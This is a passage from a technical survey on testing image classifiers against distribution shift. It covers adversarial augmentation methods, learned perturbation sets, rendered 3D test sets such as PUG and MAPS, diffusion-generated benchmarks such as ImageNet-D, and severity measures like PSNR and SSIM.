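where $v$ and $v'$ are the classifier's features for the original and edited images. The penalty is essentially the one from ADA, and Zheng and colleagues include it so that the edits don't destroy all the information in the image. Suppose that at the current settings this quantity rises at a rate of 0.2 per unit of brightness and falls at a rate of 0.5 per unit of hue. With the step size from the digit experiments, also 0.2, the next step raises the brightness setting by 0.04 and lowers the hue setting by 0.1.

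The penalty can rule out settings that fool the classifier. For example, editing might raise an image's loss from 0.1 to 2.1. With $\lambda = 100$, as in the digit experiments, the edited image then scores higher than the original only if its features have moved by a squared distance of less than 0.02.

The method takes up to 20 such steps for each digit and up to 50 for each photograph or drawing. It then adds the edited images to the training set and repeats, as ADA does. The table compares the results with those of ADA and of RandAugment, which applies ordinary edits at random. All three columns give average accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image. The classifier trained on photographs for PACS and for DomainNet, which has 345 classes.

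| Training | Digits | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA | 54.6% | 37.8% | 24.3% |
| RandAugment | 66.4% | 44.6% | 26.3% |
| AdvST | 80.1% | 64.1% | 27.1% |

The gains are large on digits and PACS but small on DomainNet, where AdvST got only 5.9% of quick doodles right. Some of the improvement comes from other parts of the training procedure. In Zheng and colleagues' ablation on digits, which used a variant that also rewards uncertain predictions, adding the edits raised accuracy from 59.3% to 77.0%, and then adding two terms to the training loss raised it to 80.0%.

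A plot of the digit images gives more direct evidence that these shifts are larger than ADA's. Zheng and colleagues used a network trained only on MNIST to compute features for 1,000 images from each method, then projected the features onto two dimensions. Most of ADA's images lay very close to MNIST, while AdvST's spread over much of the area that the four unfamiliar datasets occupied. Such projections can distort distances, so the plot doesn't show how much larger the shifts are, but the difference agrees with the accuracy figures.

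As with ADA, the strength of the penalty mattered little. Changing $\lambda$ never lowered average accuracy by more than 2 points on digits or 1.5 points on PACS. The list of edits mattered more. Removing any one of the 12 lowered average accuracy on digits, though the effect varied by dataset. Scaling helped most on USPS, whose digits are larger than MNIST's. Translation helped most on SYN, but removing it improved accuracy on MNIST-M. This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that training helps most with corruptions that resemble the training images. AdvST can prepare a classifier only for shifts that its edits can imitate, so part of its success on digits comes from a well-chosen list.

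### What the search contributes

A method can produce large, varied changes without an adversary. If RandConv or AugMix, which blends edited copies of an image, worked as well as ALT, the search would be unnecessary. Gokhale and colleagues compared both with ALT on the digit datasets, PACS and Office-Home, which has photographs, product pictures, clip art and artworks of everyday objects. For the digits, they trained the classifier on MNIST. For PACS and Office-Home, the table averages the results of training on each kind of image in turn and testing on the other three.

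| Training | Adversarial search | Digits | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | No | 54.6% | 60.0% | 58.4% |
| RandConv | No | 72.9% | 60.3% | 54.7% |
| ALT alone | Yes | 72.5% | 63.6% | 59.2% |
| ALT with AugMix | Yes | 74.4% | 64.7% | 59.4% |

On digits, ALT on its own performs about as well as RandConv, and both score about 18 points higher than ADA. ADA chooses its changes adversarially but keeps them small, while RandConv makes large changes at random. On this benchmark, then, making large changes helped much more than choosing them adversarially.

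The kind of change probably matters as well as its size, because AugMix also makes visible changes and does no better on digits than ADA. House numbers and MNIST-M differ from MNIST mostly in their colours, backgrounds and textures, and a random filter alters colour and texture. On Office-Home, AugMix is almost 4 points ahead of RandConv, the reverse of their order on digits. ALT does well on all three benchmarks, which is a better argument for it than its average on any one of them. A tester who doesn't know which shifts a classifier handles badly has a similar reason to prefer a method that adapts.

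More variety seems to help a little, but not always. Adding AugMix to ALT raised accuracy by 1.9 points on digits, 1.1 on PACS and 0.2 on Office-Home. But combining RandConv with AugMix, without an adversary, gave only 61.7% on PACS and 54.0% on Office-Home.

ALT's 3-point lead over RandConv on PACS may not come from the search either. ALT's network has several layers, while RandConv uses a single filter, so the two would produce different images even if ALT took no search steps. The lead also depends on the training images. ALT was 8 points ahead after training on cartoons and 4 points behind after training on sketches. Comparing ALT with ten search steps to ALT with none would isolate the effect of the search.

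The ten steps may change little. With the initialisation that Gokhale and colleagues used and three colour channels, a weight in the first layer of $g$ typically starts about 0.27 from zero. Their step size was 0.000005 on digits and 0.00005 on PACS. With plain gradient ascent, changing such a weight by 10% in ten steps would take an average gradient of about 540 on digits and 54 on PACS. Gradients that large are possible, because every pixel in the image contributes to them. Still, ALT's images may depend more on the random starting weights than on the search, especially on digits, where the step size was smallest and the result was a near-tie.

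Making $g$ more complicated didn't help much. Between two and six layers, accuracy varied by at most 1.4 points on digits, 1.0 on PACS and 0.4 on Office-Home, with no consistent trend.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared random and adversarial settings more closely in *Adversarial and Random Transformations for Robust Domain Adaptation and Generalization*. They trained classifiers on three of the PACS styles and tested them on the fourth. In one version, they shifted, sheared, rotated or flipped the training images at random. In another, a network learned to choose the most harmful combination of similar geometric changes. Average accuracy was 75.5% with random changes and 76.2% with adversarial ones. When both versions also changed colours at random, accuracy rose to 76.5% and 77.4%, respectively.

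The search therefore added less than a point on average, though it added about 3 points when the test images were sketches. These gains are probably a fairer estimate of the search's effect than AdvST's 14-point lead over RandAugment on digits, because Xiao and colleagues kept the rest of the training the same. However, the two sets of geometric changes weren't identical, and each figure is an average of only three runs.

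These are all training results, and the search could still be useful for testing despite the near-tie. Training on random filters may teach a classifier as much as training on adversarial ones, even if the adversarial ones cause many more errors in a classifier trained on neither. Judging the search's value for testing requires comparing how much each kind of image lowers a fixed classifier's accuracy.

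### Learned perturbation sets

Nobody has a formula for the way that snow or evening light changes a street scene, so a standard list of edits can't include it. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, let a generator learn such a change from pairs of images, one ordinary and one altered. The generator $g$ takes an image $x$ and a short list of numbers $z$, called a latent vector, and produces an altered version. The images that it can produce from all sufficiently short vectors form the perturbation set:

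$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{\,g(z,x) : \|z\| \le \epsilon\,\}$$

An attack can then use gradient ascent to search this ball for the worst $z$. The ball limits the latent vector, not the pixels, so the resulting image can be far from the original.

A learned set might fail to contain the real changes. To check this, Wong and Kolter take a real altered image $\tilde{x}$ that the generator didn't train on and look for the vector that best reproduces it:

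$$\min_{\|z\|\le\epsilon} d\big(g(z,x), \tilde{x}\big)$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two images. If the remaining difference is small for most such images, the set covers the real change well. For corrupted CIFAR-10 images it was 0.005, compared with 0.029 for vectors drawn at random. The check works in one direction only. It can reveal that the set leaves out real changes, but not that the set also contains images that no real change would produce, and an adversarial search may well find those.

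Wong and Kolter applied the method to rotated and skewed digits, CIFAR-10 corruptions and indoor lighting, and used the learned sets for both training and evaluation. The need for pairs is a serious restriction. A room is easy to photograph under several lamps, but the same street is harder to photograph with and without snow, and no photograph corresponds exactly to a given sketch. Because the generator reproduces changes like those in its training pairs, the tester must also already have examples of the shift.

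An attack that finds no error doesn't prove that there is none. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) joins the generator and the classifier into a single network whose input is $z$. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that this network gives the correct label for every $z$ in the ball. Exact reasoning about a large network is too slow, so the verifier replaces each curved function with a simpler region that contains the curve. The regions cover everything the real network can do, so a proof that holds for them also holds for the network. They also include values the network can't produce, so an error the verifier finds may not be real, and the method tightens the region around that point and tries again.

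Such a proof covers only what the generator can produce. When the verifier finds a real counterexample, a person has to inspect it, because the generator may have produced an image so poor that no classifier should be expected to recognise it. The size of the ball isn't a consistent measure of severity because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the generator rescales it for each image. The same radius can therefore allow a large change to one image and a small change to another.

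So far, the approach has been applied to problems much simpler than certifying a large classifier on photographs. Wu and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included a version of the task in which verifiers had to certify that an MNIST classifier recognises digits under a learned shearing effect.

### Searching inside generative models

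Large image generators offer a richer space to search. Calian and colleagues at DeepMind adversarially adjusted the parameters of image-to-image models to produce training images, much as ALT adjusts the weights of its small network. A method related to ALT searches over properties with names, such as an object's size, shape, material and position. As Gokhale describes it, a generator redraws the image $x$ with new properties $\alpha'$ in place of the original $\alpha$, and the search maximises

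$$\ell\big(f(g(x,\alpha')), y\big) + \gamma\,\|\alpha - \alpha'\|^2$$

The important difference from ADA and AdvST is the plus sign, which rewards the search for moving away from the original. A test of severe shift needs this, and the label stays correct provided that none of the listed properties affects it. In one experiment the task was to name an object's colour, so the search could change its shape and material freely. The drawback is that somebody has to list the properties and build a generator that controls them.

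Diffusion models don't need a predefined list of transformations. They learn to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes a common way to attack image classifiers with them. The attacker runs the denoising process backwards to find the latent version of a particular photograph, changes that latent version, and uses the model to turn it back into an image. Because the model has learned what images usually look like, the result is more likely to look natural than an image found by searching over pixels.

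Images that look natural can still be only a small shift from the originals. The search starts from the latent version of the original photograph, so a short search may end nearby for the same reason that ADA's does. Attackers who want a change to go unnoticed also have reason to penalize visible differences. A tester who borrows such an attack should remove that penalty and measure how far the images move. Without the penalty, however, the generative model can turn a dog into a convincing cat, in which case a classifier that answers "cat" is correct.

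*Deep Domain-Adversarial Image Generation for Domain Generalisation* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2020) addresses this risk by changing the goal of the search. It trains a network to transform images so that the main classifier still recognises the object, but a second classifier, which labels images as photographs, cartoons or sketches, gets the style wrong. The search therefore favours images that are unfamiliar in style but still readable. When models were trained on three datasets of digits and tested on a fourth, this raised average accuracy from 73.7% to 77.6%. The method needs training images in several styles, so it doesn't work with a single source domain. Its images would also be a poor test of the classifier that helped to produce them, because the method rejects changes that this classifier can't handle. They could be a useful test of other models, though.

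### Turning a training method into a test

ALT and AdvST both alternate between searching for hard images and training on them. A tester needs only the search, with a few changes.

The classifier that guides the search has to stay fixed. If the search ran during training, the classifier would keep changing, and images from different rounds would exploit the weaknesses of different classifiers. The tester therefore trains the classifier in the ordinary way, freezes it, and then runs the search for all the images. The frozen classifier is called a surrogate model if the images are used to test other classifiers. A surrogate is necessary when the model being tested is available only through a company's website, because the search needs gradients that the company doesn't reveal.

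The search also needs a fixed budget. For a brightness-and-hue chain, this would include the permitted range of each setting, the step size, the number of steps and the number of random starting points. AdvST stops early if the loss has nearly stopped rising, which saves time in training but searches some images more thoroughly than others. The ranges have to be explicit because AdvST's penalty depends on the surrogate's features, so the same value of $\lambda$ would permit different changes with another surrogate. ALT has no ranges, so a tester would have to measure the size of each change afterwards.

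After the search, the tester runs the images through models that were not used in it. The surrogate's accuracy should be reported separately, since the search chose the images to make it fail. If the tester keeps only the images that the surrogate misclassified, the surrogate's accuracy is zero by construction and the set no longer represents the source photographs. Keeping every image avoids both problems. Models with designs and training data similar to the surrogate's may also be at a disadvantage, because such models often make similar mistakes. Running the search with several different surrogates and comparing the rankings would show how much this matters.

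Random settings are a good control for the search. If the search evaluates 100 settings for each image, the tester can try 100 random settings from the same ranges and keep the one with the highest loss on the surrogate. A single random setting for each image gives a second baseline. Suppose a new model's accuracy is 90% on the original photographs, 75% with single random settings and 73% with the searched ones. The transformation then accounts for nearly all of the difficulty, and most of what the search added was specific to the surrogate. If the searched images lowered accuracy to 40%, the search would have found a weakness that the two models share.

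The models being tested may already have trained on these transformations. Rotation, cropping and colour changes are standard in training, so a model can do well on AdvST's images because it trained on similar ones. A random multi-layer filter like ALT's is less common, but a model trained with RandConv would have a similar advantage. Searching over a familiar transformation only finds its least familiar settings within the permitted ranges.

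The alternative to a surrogate is to search separately against every model. This comes closer to each model's own worst case, and no model benefits from being unlike the surrogate. But each model then faces different images, and a model can score high because the search worked badly on it. For instance, a gradient search barely moves when a model is very confident. Random transformation settings don't depend on gradients, so if they cause more errors in a model than the search does, the search has failed and the model's high score is weak evidence of robustness.

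## Rendering and generating new scenes

Editing a photograph can change its colours, textures and outlines, but showing the back of a bus photographed from the front requires a new picture. The tester can render a three-dimensional model of the object, which gives exact control over the scene. Alternatively, the tester can describe the scene in words to an image generator, which doesn't require such a model but gives less reliable control.

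### Rendering objects in unusual poses

A three-dimensional object model is usually a mesh, a surface made of small triangles, wrapped in an image that supplies its colours and texture. A rendering program combines the mesh with a camera, lights and a background, and calculates the colour of every pixel. The tester can change one setting and hold the others fixed. The label comes from the mesh, so a model of a school bus keeps the label "school bus" in every pose, even if the picture no longer looks like a school bus.

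In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested classifiers on rendered images of objects in unusual poses. They bought about 100 3D models of vehicles and other things found in traffic, then kept the 30 that looked most realistic and that Inception-v3, a Google network trained on ImageNet, recognised with confidence. Inception-v3 was right 83.2% of the time on ordinary views of these objects, compared with 77.5% on ImageNet photographs. They then randomly rotated each object in all directions and randomly placed it within the camera's view. Inception-v3's median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09% on these images.

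The results on ordinary views suggest that rendering itself didn't cause the failures, although the 83.2% is so high partly because the models were chosen from those the network recognised. The 3.09% is harder to interpret because the objects could be very close to the camera or far away, so some pictures probably show only a speck or a patch of paint. Alcorn and colleagues found many misclassified images that people can recognise, but they also call classifying an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. The 3.09% would measure robustness only if it were limited to poses that people recognise.

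Their experiment with small turns is less open to this objection, because few people would stop recognising a fire engine after such a turn. They started from poses that the network classified correctly and changed one setting at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically 8.0 degrees for pitch (tipping forward or back), 9.2 degrees for roll and 10.3 degrees for yaw (turning as if on a turntable).

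Alcorn and colleagues also found that poses which fooled Inception-v3 fooled other classifiers. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of selected poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence, but it also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so this result is little evidence of a shared weakness. The result for YOLOv3, a network that locates and names objects, is more informative. YOLOv3 was right on 24.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong and on 81.0% of a sample that Inception-v3 got right.

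A tester can also search for bad poses, much as the methods in the previous section search for bad filter weights or colour changes. Most renderers don't supply gradients, but the tester can estimate them by rendering the scene twice for each setting $w_i$, once with a slightly higher value and once with a slightly lower one:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{L(w_i + h/2) - L(w_i - h/2)}{h}$$

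Alcorn and colleagues used this method to search for poses that would make the classifier give a specific wrong label. It succeeded in a median of 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random search.

Training on unusual poses helped mainly with the objects used in training. After AlexNet was trained on random poses of 30 objects, its error rate on new poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had apparently learned what those 30 meshes look like from every side, but little about their classes in general. Similarly, test results from one mesh per class may not apply to other objects of that class.

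### Changing one property at a time

*PUG* (Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues, 2023) used Unreal Engine, software for making video games, to build larger test sets. Its PUG: ImageNet set has 88,328 images of 724 object models from 151 ImageNet classes. The set covers 64 backgrounds, 18 camera orientations, 18 object orientations, seven sizes, nine textures and seven light levels, and each image differs from a standard scene in only one of these ways. The table gives the accuracy of five of the 11 models tested.

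| Model | ImageNet photographs | Object yaw | Object roll | Size | Texture | Light | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 38.0% | 22.9% | 35.7% | 27.0% | 13.6% | 29.5% |
| ViT-Large | 85.8% | 52.4% | 28.4% | 46.4% | 42.9% | 8.9% | 34.6% |
| Swin | 83.6% | 56.9% | 34.2% | 52.9% | 40.1% | 19.1% | 42.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 47.5% | 28.5% | 43.1% | 35.0% | 6.1% | 30.9% |
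| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 51.8% | 26.4% | 50.6% | 41.1% | 4.3% | 33.0% |

All the scores on rendered images are far below those on photographs, but the difference combines the effect of the changed property with any effect of the rendering itself. Separating the two requires each model's accuracy on the standard scene, which is missing from the published comparison. For example, if ResNet-50 classified 45% of the standard scenes correctly, turning the object would account for 7 points of its 43-point drop.

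Comparisons between models avoid some of this problem. Swin, a vision transformer, did best on every property in the table except texture, even though two of the other models were more accurate on photographs. Bordes and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and robustness on their test. With 11 models, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to be significant. The correlation for background changes is about 0.44 in their results, so a moderate relationship could easily exist.

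Testers who train the classifier themselves can also use rendering to guarantee that a kind of image is new to it. PUG: Animals contains 215,040 images, covering every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles. Bordes and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 50 of the backgrounds and tested it on the other 14. It scored over 99% on its training images and 80% on the new backgrounds. Both sets used the same animal meshes, so unfamiliar animals can't explain the difference. In ordinary photographs, a new background usually comes with a new animal.

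### Sampling many settings at once

*MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent rendered test that covers many more objects, with 2,618 object models from 560 ImageNet classes. Its program renders them on demand and controls nine settings: the camera's distance, roll, elevation and position around the object; the light's power and two angles; and the hue and saturation of a plain background.

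To check the meshes, they reversed the adversarial search and looked for a scene in which a classifier would recognise each one. The search succeeded for 98.6% of the meshes with AlexNet and 99.5% with ResNet-50. Five meshes failed with every classifier they tried. Most of these were long, thin objects, such as trains, that took up few pixels. A vision transformer recognised all five when the camera moved closer. The check shows that each object is recognisable in at least one view, but not that it is recognisable in every view.

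Galella and colleagues then tested 20 classifiers on meshes from 100 classes, with 5,000 images per mesh. They chose the settings by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each setting into 5,000 slices and uses every slice once, so that even a modest sample covers the full range. For each image they recorded the margin

$$y_c = z_c - \max_{i\neq c} z_i$$

where $z_c$ is the classifier's raw score for the correct label and the other term is its highest score for any wrong one. The margin is positive when the answer is right. A regression then estimated how much each setting raised or lowered it.

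Camera distance and elevation were among the three strongest influences for all 20 classifiers. Moving the camera away lowered the margin, and very high or very low viewpoints were particularly harmful. Classifiers with similar accuracy could have different weaknesses. For instance, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet were about equally accurate on photographs and renders but responded very differently to background saturation and light power.

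Galella and colleagues suggest that ImageNet has too few photographs from such distances and heights. That is plausible, but objects also lose detail as the camera moves away. The camera's distance varied from 1 to 8, and an object 200 pixels wide at a distance of 1 would be about 25 pixels wide at 8. People might also do worse on the more distant images.

The ranking of the settings also depends on the ranges the researchers chose. The regression divides each setting by its spread to put them all on a common scale, so doubling the range of distances would probably make distance look more important. The choice of ranges may be why lighting had little influence in this test but produced the lowest scores in PUG. Comparing two classifiers on the same setting is safer than comparing two settings.

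### What limits rendered tests

Rendered tests used to have very few objects, but large collections of meshes now exist. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) used 8,200 models of household goods, each rendered from 72 angles. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) started with 46,207 models in 1,156 categories but kept only 14,789, dropping objects that a classifier rarely got right or that had no clear winning label. This filter removes mislabelled meshes, but also some of the objects that are hardest to classify.

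Finding several good meshes for a particular ImageNet class is still difficult. MAPS has a median of four meshes per class. It includes over 80% of ImageNet's classes of musical instruments, furniture and vehicles, but only about 13% of its mammal classes, partly because it has five of the 118 dog breeds.

*Design and Implementation of an Unreal Engine 5 Plugin* (Gutbier, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Bamberg, is an example of how the shortage affects a test. Gutbier rendered 86,016 images using only free meshes. The images show 28 objects, four in each of seven classes, in every combination of eight backgrounds, six materials, four light colours and eight camera positions, with and without fog. With so few objects, the images provide little evidence of how the results would carry over to other cups or hammers.

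The best of eight classifiers, a large ConvNeXt, scored 37.5%. It scored 70.5% on Gutbier's easiest images, which show the front of the object in its normal material, under white light and without fog. The added changes therefore account for about 33 points of the loss, and the rest of the gap to ordinary ImageNet accuracy was already present on the easiest images. Replacing an object's normal material with a checkerboard lowered accuracy from 49% to 25%, averaged over all the other settings.

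Weather is hard to render well. Bordes and colleagues left weather and occlusion for future work, and MAPS has neither. Gutbier used a fixed density setting for fog, but its visible effect depended on the lighting. In some scenes the fog dimmed only the background, and in others it hid almost everything except a faint outline, so the density setting can't serve as a scale of severity. The ConvNeXt model's accuracy rose from about 36% without fog to 40% with it. Gutbier suggests that the fog removed distracting backgrounds, which may be right.

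### How a diffusion model makes an image

A text-to-image diffusion model can draw rain or fog without a mesh or a simulation of the weather. It learns by removing noise from captioned images. In each training step, a program adds a random amount of noise $\eta$ to an image, and a network predicts that noise from the noisy image $x_t$, the noise level $t$ and the caption $c$. Training reduces the average squared error of the prediction $\hat\eta$:

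$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\eta - \hat\eta(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and a written prompt. The network predicts the noise in the image, the program subtracts part of that noise, and these two steps repeat many times. Each prediction depends on the prompt, so the picture gradually matches it more closely, and different starting noise leads to a different picture. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, runs these steps on a compressed version of the image and then expands the result into pixels.

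### Matching the generator to the training data

Prompting Stable Diffusion for a new scene can introduce shifts besides the intended one. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) tested an ImageNet classifier on images generated from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass", and the classifier got only 2% of them right. The main cause was the lack of food on the plates, not the grass. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, while Stable Diffusion's were almost always empty.

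Their solution uses textual inversion, a method that teaches the generator a new word from example pictures. Before a diffusion model uses a prompt, it turns each word into a vector. Textual inversion adds a made-up word whose vector $v$ is adjustable and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It then looks for

$$v^* = \arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\eta - \hat\eta(x_t, t, c(v))\big\|^2$$

where the images are now real training photographs of one class, and $c(v)$ is a caption such as "a photo of a ___" with the new word in the blank. This is the generator's own training objective, but the only thing that changes is the vector. The best $v$ is the one that most helps the model to reconstruct ImageNet's plates, including the food on them.

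Vendrow and colleagues learned a word for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, adjusting each word over 3,000 steps. In the plate example, the classifier was right on 90% of the images generated from the new word alone, 75% when they added grass to the prompt, and 6% when they asked for empty plates. They also photographed real plates, with and without food, on a table and in the grass. The classifier's answers on these photos confirmed that the problem was the missing food, so the 2% reflected a real weakness that had little to do with grass.

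The 90% figure provides a baseline, which the PUG results lack. Both sets of images come from the same generator, so any general difficulty with generated images affects both. The 15-point difference is therefore a fairer estimate of the effect of grass.

The full benchmark, ImageNet\*, covers 23 shifts:

- **Places:** grass, beach, forest, water, road and rocks
- **Weather:** snow, rain and fog
- **Light:** bright sunlight, dusk, night and studio lighting
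- **Object colour:** blue, green, red, yellow and orange
- **Added content:** a person or a flower
- **Style:** oil painting, pencil sketch and embroidery

Vendrow and colleagues automatically filtered out images that lacked the object or the shift, then measured the average drop in accuracy that each shift caused across many classifiers. They plotted these drops against the slope of the line that relates accuracy on shifted images to accuracy on unshifted ones. With a slope of 0.5, a classifier that is 10 points more accurate than another on unshifted images would be expected to be only 5 points more accurate on shifted ones.

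Shifts that lower accuracy by similar amounts can have different slopes. Water and studio lighting caused similar drops, but improvement elsewhere helped much more with water than with studio lighting. Changes in lighting generally had lower slopes than changes of background, and changes in object colour fell in between. Pencil sketches and embroidery were far from all the other shifts in both drop and slope.

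Some prompts worked much better than others. The filter kept 92.6% of the unshifted images and 80.3% of those in the grass, but only 48.3% of those in the rain and 29.9% of those with a person. Vendrow and colleagues left out any class with fewer than five images left for a given shift. They compared each shift with unshifted images of the same classes, so the drop in accuracy for each shift is a fair measurement, but two shifts may cover different classes. The results also leave out combinations of class and shift that the generator couldn't produce, which may be among the most unusual.

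The words "in the snow" don't specify how much snow, so these shifts aren't graded by strength. They also may not be new to web-trained models, because Stable Diffusion learned from captioned web images too.

### Collecting the images that models get wrong

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, wanted the generator to produce harder images. Most of what Stable Diffusion made was too easy, so they generated a large pool and kept only the failures:

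1. They took 113 object classes and paired each with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, which gives 61,811 combinations. Typical prompts were "a backpack in the wheat field" and "a backpack made of leather".
2. They ran four surrogate models on the images and kept those that all four misclassified. Three were versions of CLIP, and the fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50.
3. Graduate students and then online workers checked whether the object was recognisable or could serve as the named object.

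The result is 4,835 images, of which 3,764 have unusual backgrounds, 498 unusual textures and 573 unusual materials. If the researchers generated the same number of images for each combination, images with unusual materials were about twice as likely to pass every step as those with unusual backgrounds.

Zhang and colleagues report accuracy drops of up to 60 points compared with ImageNet. Since the surrogates necessarily score zero, the evidence comes from the 25 models outside the final selection. The table shows eight of these models.

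| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7% | 12.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.1% | 12.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7% | 9.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.1% | 72.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (13 billion parameters) | 86.8% | 72.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 72.0% |

The last four are vision-language models, and they had an easier task. They chose between the correct label and the wrong label that CLIP ViT-L/14 ranked highest, so guessing would score about 50%. LLaVA therefore did no better than guessing. On unusual materials it scored 36.3%, so it usually chose the wrong label. That may be because LLaVA processes images with CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the surrogates, and so is not fully independent of the selection.

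The other models' failures are evidence that the surrogates' mistakes are widely shared. If ViT-B/16's mistakes had been unrelated to the surrogates', selecting images that the surrogates got wrong wouldn't have lowered its accuracy. CLIP ViT-B/16 did better than every ImageNet-trained model, even though the selection should have put it at a disadvantage because three of the four surrogates were versions of CLIP.

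### How much of the drop comes from selection

Shared mistakes don't show that unusual backgrounds and materials caused the drop. Before selection, CLIP ViT-L/14 correctly classified 95.8% of the images with unusual backgrounds, 94.0% with unusual textures and 93.8% with unusual materials. Its accuracy on real ImageNet photographs was 74.6%, so the generated scenes were generally easy for this model. Because all four surrogates had to misclassify an image for it to qualify, no more than 4.2% of the background images could have qualified, and ImageNet-D's scores measure accuracy only on the small fraction of images that did.

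Zhang and colleagues also applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs, keeping those that all the surrogates got wrong.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Selected ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

All three models did worse on the selected photographs than on ImageNet-D, so a drop this large can occur with no distribution shift other than the selection itself. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because people checked the generated images, while the selected photographs probably include some that ImageNet labels wrongly. Still, the result is a serious objection to attributing the 60-point drop to new backgrounds, textures and materials. It does support the narrower conclusion Zhang and colleagues draw, that generated images are about as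 good as natural ones at revealing failures in new models, and cheaper to collect.

Several augmentation methods that improve ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-C didn't help on ImageNet-D. DeepAugment, for example, lowered the network's mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C from 81.7 to 70.3, but its accuracy on ImageNet-D fell from 10.2% to 9.4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C doesn't represent real robustness. A more cautious reading is that training on corrupted images doesn't teach a network to recognise a painted ladle. The ImageNet-D images may also be unusually hard for any network of ResNet-50's design, because one of the surrogates used to select them was a ResNet-50.

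Training on generated images helped. The researchers fine-tuned a small network, ResNet-18, with about 111,000 extra images that the surrogates had classified correctly. Its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9%, compared with 10.4% when the extra images were ImageNet photographs. On ObjectNet, a set of real photographs with varied viewpoints and backgrounds, accuracy was 26.1% with the generated images and 24.8% with the ImageNet photographs. The much larger advantage on ImageNet-D suggests that the network mostly learned to handle this generator's pictures, with a small benefit for real ones.

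A control set would separate the effect of the scenes from that of the selection. The tester could generate plain images of the same objects, with prompts such as "a photo of a backpack", and put them through the same surrogates and human checks. If the selection kept 5 in every 1,000 plain images and 40 in every 1,000 with unusual materials, unusual materials would make a shared failure eight times as likely. Accuracy on the whole pool before selection would show how often models not used in the selection fail on such scenes.

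## Setting the strength of a shift

A prompt for a backpack "in the snow" may produce a light dusting or a blizzard. If a classifier gets 70% of such pictures right, the tester can't tell whether it fails as soon as snow appears or only when snow buries the object. A test with only one amount of snow can also be misleading when comparing classifiers, since one might score 90% in light snow and 40% in heavy snow while another scores 80% and 70%. To find how strong a shift has to be before a classifier fails, a tester has to vary the strength and hold everything else constant.

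Programmed corruptions already have a parameter that controls their strength, such as the standard deviation of the noise or the width of the blur. These parameters are hard to compare across corruptions. For example, it isn't obvious whether noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is stronger than a blur three pixels wide.

### Matching corruptions by image similarity

One solution is to measure how much each corrupted image differs from its original. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) does this pixel by pixel. For an image $x$ with $n$ values between 0 and 1 and a corrupted copy $x'$, it is

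$$\text{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2\right)$$

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels (dB), and a lower PSNR means a larger change. If every pixel value changes by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the PSNR is 20 dB. PSNR expresses the straight-line distance between the two images on a logarithmic scale, adjusted for image size. For example, the furthest point of the 8/255 norm ball is at about 30 dB whatever the image size.

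The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares patterns as well. It slides a small window over both images and calculates, for each position,

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu\mu' + c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2)}{(\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + c_1)(\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + c_2)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the mean values in the two windows, $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma'^2$ are the variances, $\sigma_{xx'}$ is the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical images and falls as they diverge.

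Two shifts with the same PSNR can have different SSIMs. In a window with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives a PSNR of 20 dB and an SSIM of about 0.98, because the pattern stays intact. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives the same PSNR, but the SSIM is only about 0.67 because the noise disturbs the pattern.

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* used PSNR and SSIM to match six new corruptions to the severity levels of ImageNet-C. These imitate faults in sensors and transmission, such as dead pixels, missing scan lines and a large patch that blocks part of the view. The researchers measured 500 images at each setting before testing any model. At level 1, they aimed for a PSNR of about 25 dB and a high SSIM. At level 5, they aimed for a PSNR of 12 to 14 dB and an SSIM of 0.30 to 0.40.

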